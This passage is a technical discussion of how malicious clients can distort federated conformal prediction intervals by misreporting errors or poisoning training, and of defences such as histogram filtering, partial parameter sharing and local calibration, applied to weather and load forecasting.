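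Coverage falls somewhat when the server assumes the wrong share of malicious clients. In a test on photographs, coverage was 90.8 percent when the server assumed 25 percent of the clients were malicious, 86.8 percent when it assumed 5 percent, and 88.0 percent when it assumed 45 percent. The paper gives the true share as both 25 and 40 percent, but the results fit 25. Overestimating the number of attackers reduces coverage because the server also discards honest clients, and the remaining errors no longer represent everyone.

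Kang and colleagues prove a limit on how far coverage can stray from the target. Apart from terms for differences between honest clients and for the binning, the limit is

$$P=\frac{H z_\beta}{2\sqrt{n}}\left(1+\frac{N_m}{n}\cdot\frac{2}{1-K_m/K_b}\right),$$

where n is the smallest number of errors held by any honest client, $N_m$ the number held by all malicious clients together, $K_m$ the number of malicious clients, and $z_\beta$ a normal quantile set by the chosen confidence level, H and $K_b$. Kang and colleagues describe the bounds as tight in a test on photographs. For ten weather institutes, however, the formula guarantees nothing. With two malicious members, a year of hourly errors each, ten bins and 95 percent confidence, P is 1.16, or 116 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 535 years of hourly data. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for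 the method than the bound is.

### Less conspicuous reports

Attackers can distort a forecast's stated uncertainty by sending plausible errors instead of zeros or huge numbers. Suppose two of ten institutes report half their true errors, and all errors follow the same normal distribution. Coverage falls to 87.6 percent, compared with 87.5 percent if they sent zeros, because nearly all the halved errors already lie below the cut-off. If the two institutes double their errors instead, the intervals become 22 percent wider. An institute in a calm climate may truly have errors half as large as the others', so a filter lenient enough to keep it might also keep attackers who halve theirs.

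In Kang and colleagues' closest test, malicious clients copied the histogram of a randomly chosen honest client. Coverage stayed between 88.3 and 91.4 percent even without a defence. Kang and colleagues argue that honest clients' errors differ much less than their updates do, because training has finished and everyone uses the same model. This argument is less convincing for load forecasts, where a factory's errors in kilowatt-hours may be a hundred times a household's. Each client could divide its errors by its own typical load before reporting them, then multiply the common cut-off by that load. An attacker could do more damage by copying the client with the largest errors rather than a random one.

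Rob-FCP also assumes that the server has the true number of errors for each client, because it collected the sample sizes during training. But the clients report those sizes themselves, so a client that claimed ten times its true number of records would have ten times the influence on the cut-off.

Comparing histograms conflicts with secure aggregation, as comparing updates does, because the server needs the individual histograms to exclude anyone. It could calculate the cut-off from their sum alone. A histogram has only about 100 numbers, so proofs about it should take little computation. A client could prove that its bins contain no negative counts and add up to an agreed total, which would keep f at the client's proper share. With ten equal institutes, though, that share is already 10 percent.

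### Poisoned training and partial sharing

Rob-FCP protects the calibration but assumes that nobody has poisoned the model. If someone has, honest calibration still limits the damage. Suppose a temperature model has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 K, and an attacker lowers all its forecasts by 2 K. The calibration errors grow, so the 90 percent interval widens from ±3.3 K to ±4.6 K. Coverage stays at 90 percent, so a user who checked only coverage would find nothing wrong, but in almost every miss the actual temperature is now above the interval.

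Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, address both stages with a method called PRISM-FCP. In each round, a client sends only M of the model's D parameters, chosen at random. Where a parameter is missing, the server uses its own current value:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k\,(w_{t+1}^k - w_t),$$

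where K is the number of clients taking part and $S_k$ keeps the M chosen parameters and sets the rest to zero. If a malicious client adds independent random noise to its parameters, only a fraction M/D of the noise energy reaches the server. Honest updates shrink too, which slows training. But honest updates keep pointing in roughly the same direction, while fresh noise tends to cancel out over many rounds.

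A steady bias does not cancel out. Partial sharing weakens the biased client's influence and the honest clients' corrections by the same factor, so the model should still reach the same bias, but more slowly. A server that used all the parameters but moved only part of the way towards each new average would also dampen random noise. The comparison includes no such method, so partial sharing may dampen noise because it takes smaller steps, not because clients share only some parameters.

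For calibration, PRISM-FCP filters histograms as Rob-FCP does, but it adds up each client's distances to the least similar clients instead of the most similar ones. This makes it harder for attackers to pass the filter by all sending the same histogram. When the number of attackers is unknown, the server can flag clients whose histograms are unusually far from the median histogram. In a simulation with 100 clients, this rule found all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged about one honest client.

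In the main tests, models predict numbers, which is closer to forecasting than the classification tasks are. One test predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. With 20 of 100 clients malicious and no defense, reporting zeros lowered coverage to 87.5 percent, the value the formula gives for f = 0.2. Reporting huge errors raised coverage to 100 percent, with intervals 365 K wide. Filtering the histograms restored 90 percent coverage and reduced the width to 74 K, and sharing a quarter of the parameters reduced it to 64 K.

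The advantage changes when the comparison is with simple defences for training. The next table shows interval widths on synthetic data, and every row uses the same kind of histogram filter. Coverage was between 89.9 and 90.1 percent in every case that finished training. The columns come from different set-ups, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training rule | Random noise | Small changes within the normal spread | Reversed updates, 40% malicious |
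|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.042 | 0.435 | Training failed |
| Partial sharing, 20% of parameters | 1.623 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
| Median | 0.440 | 0.564 | 0.501 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.583 | 0.601 | 0.483 |

Lari and colleagues designed partial sharing to resist random noise, but under that attack the median produced intervals about a quarter as wide. The plain average did best against the subtle attack in the middle column. Partial sharing's remaining advantage is that clients send 80 percent less model data. That could justify using it on a slow meter network, ideally together with the median. The combination had an interval width of 0.497 under random noise.

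In the largest test, ten clients trained a neural network with 210,945 parameters to predict a song's release year. When two of the clients added noise during training, the prediction intervals were 27.6 years wide if clients shared 30 percent of the parameters and 28.9 years wide if they shared all of them. The standard deviation across the five runs was about 4 years, so this is weak evidence that sharing fewer parameters narrows the intervals.

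### When past errors do not represent future ones

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Lari and colleagues tested time-series forecasts, whose errors are usually not exchangeable. Load forecasts, for example, may be less accurate in winter than in autumn. If an operator calibrates the intervals in autumn and the errors then grow by 25 percent, coverage falls from 90 to 81 percent. An attack in which 40 percent of clients report zeros could not lower coverage that much. A fall in coverage to 85 percent would therefore give little reason to suspect an attack.

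Forecast errors in neighbouring hours are also similar, so a year of 8,760 hourly errors contains far less information than 8,760 independent ones. Misses tend to cluster too, so an interval with exactly 90 percent coverage over a year could fail for 36 days in a row, perhaps during a cold spell, when the operator most needs it.

Conformal methods for changing data adjust the interval as new outcomes arrive. A well-known example is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It replaces the fixed error rate of 10 percent with a working rate $a_t$ and updates it after every forecast:

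$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - m_t).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast $a_t$ adjusts. After a miss, $a_t$ falls and the next interval becomes wider. In the long run, the share of misses approaches 10 percent even if the data are not exchangeable.

A shared version of this rule would adapt to drift but be no less vulnerable to false reports from malicious clients. Suppose the server sets $m_t$ to the share of clients that report a miss. If 10 percent of the clients always report one, the rule settles only when honest clients have no misses at all, and with more attackers the intervals keep growing. If the same 10 percent never report a miss, the honest miss rate rises to 11.1 percent, so coverage is again 88.9 percent.

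Each client could avoid that weakness by calibrating the shared model on its own errors. A household collects about 720 hourly errors in a month, more than enough for a 90 percent interval, and no other client can influence them. The interval also fits the household better than a common cut-off would. Local calibration is not enough for a new meter, which has few past errors, or for very rare events. A 99.9 percent interval needs at least 999 past errors, or about six weeks of hourly readings, and far more if consecutive errors are correlated.
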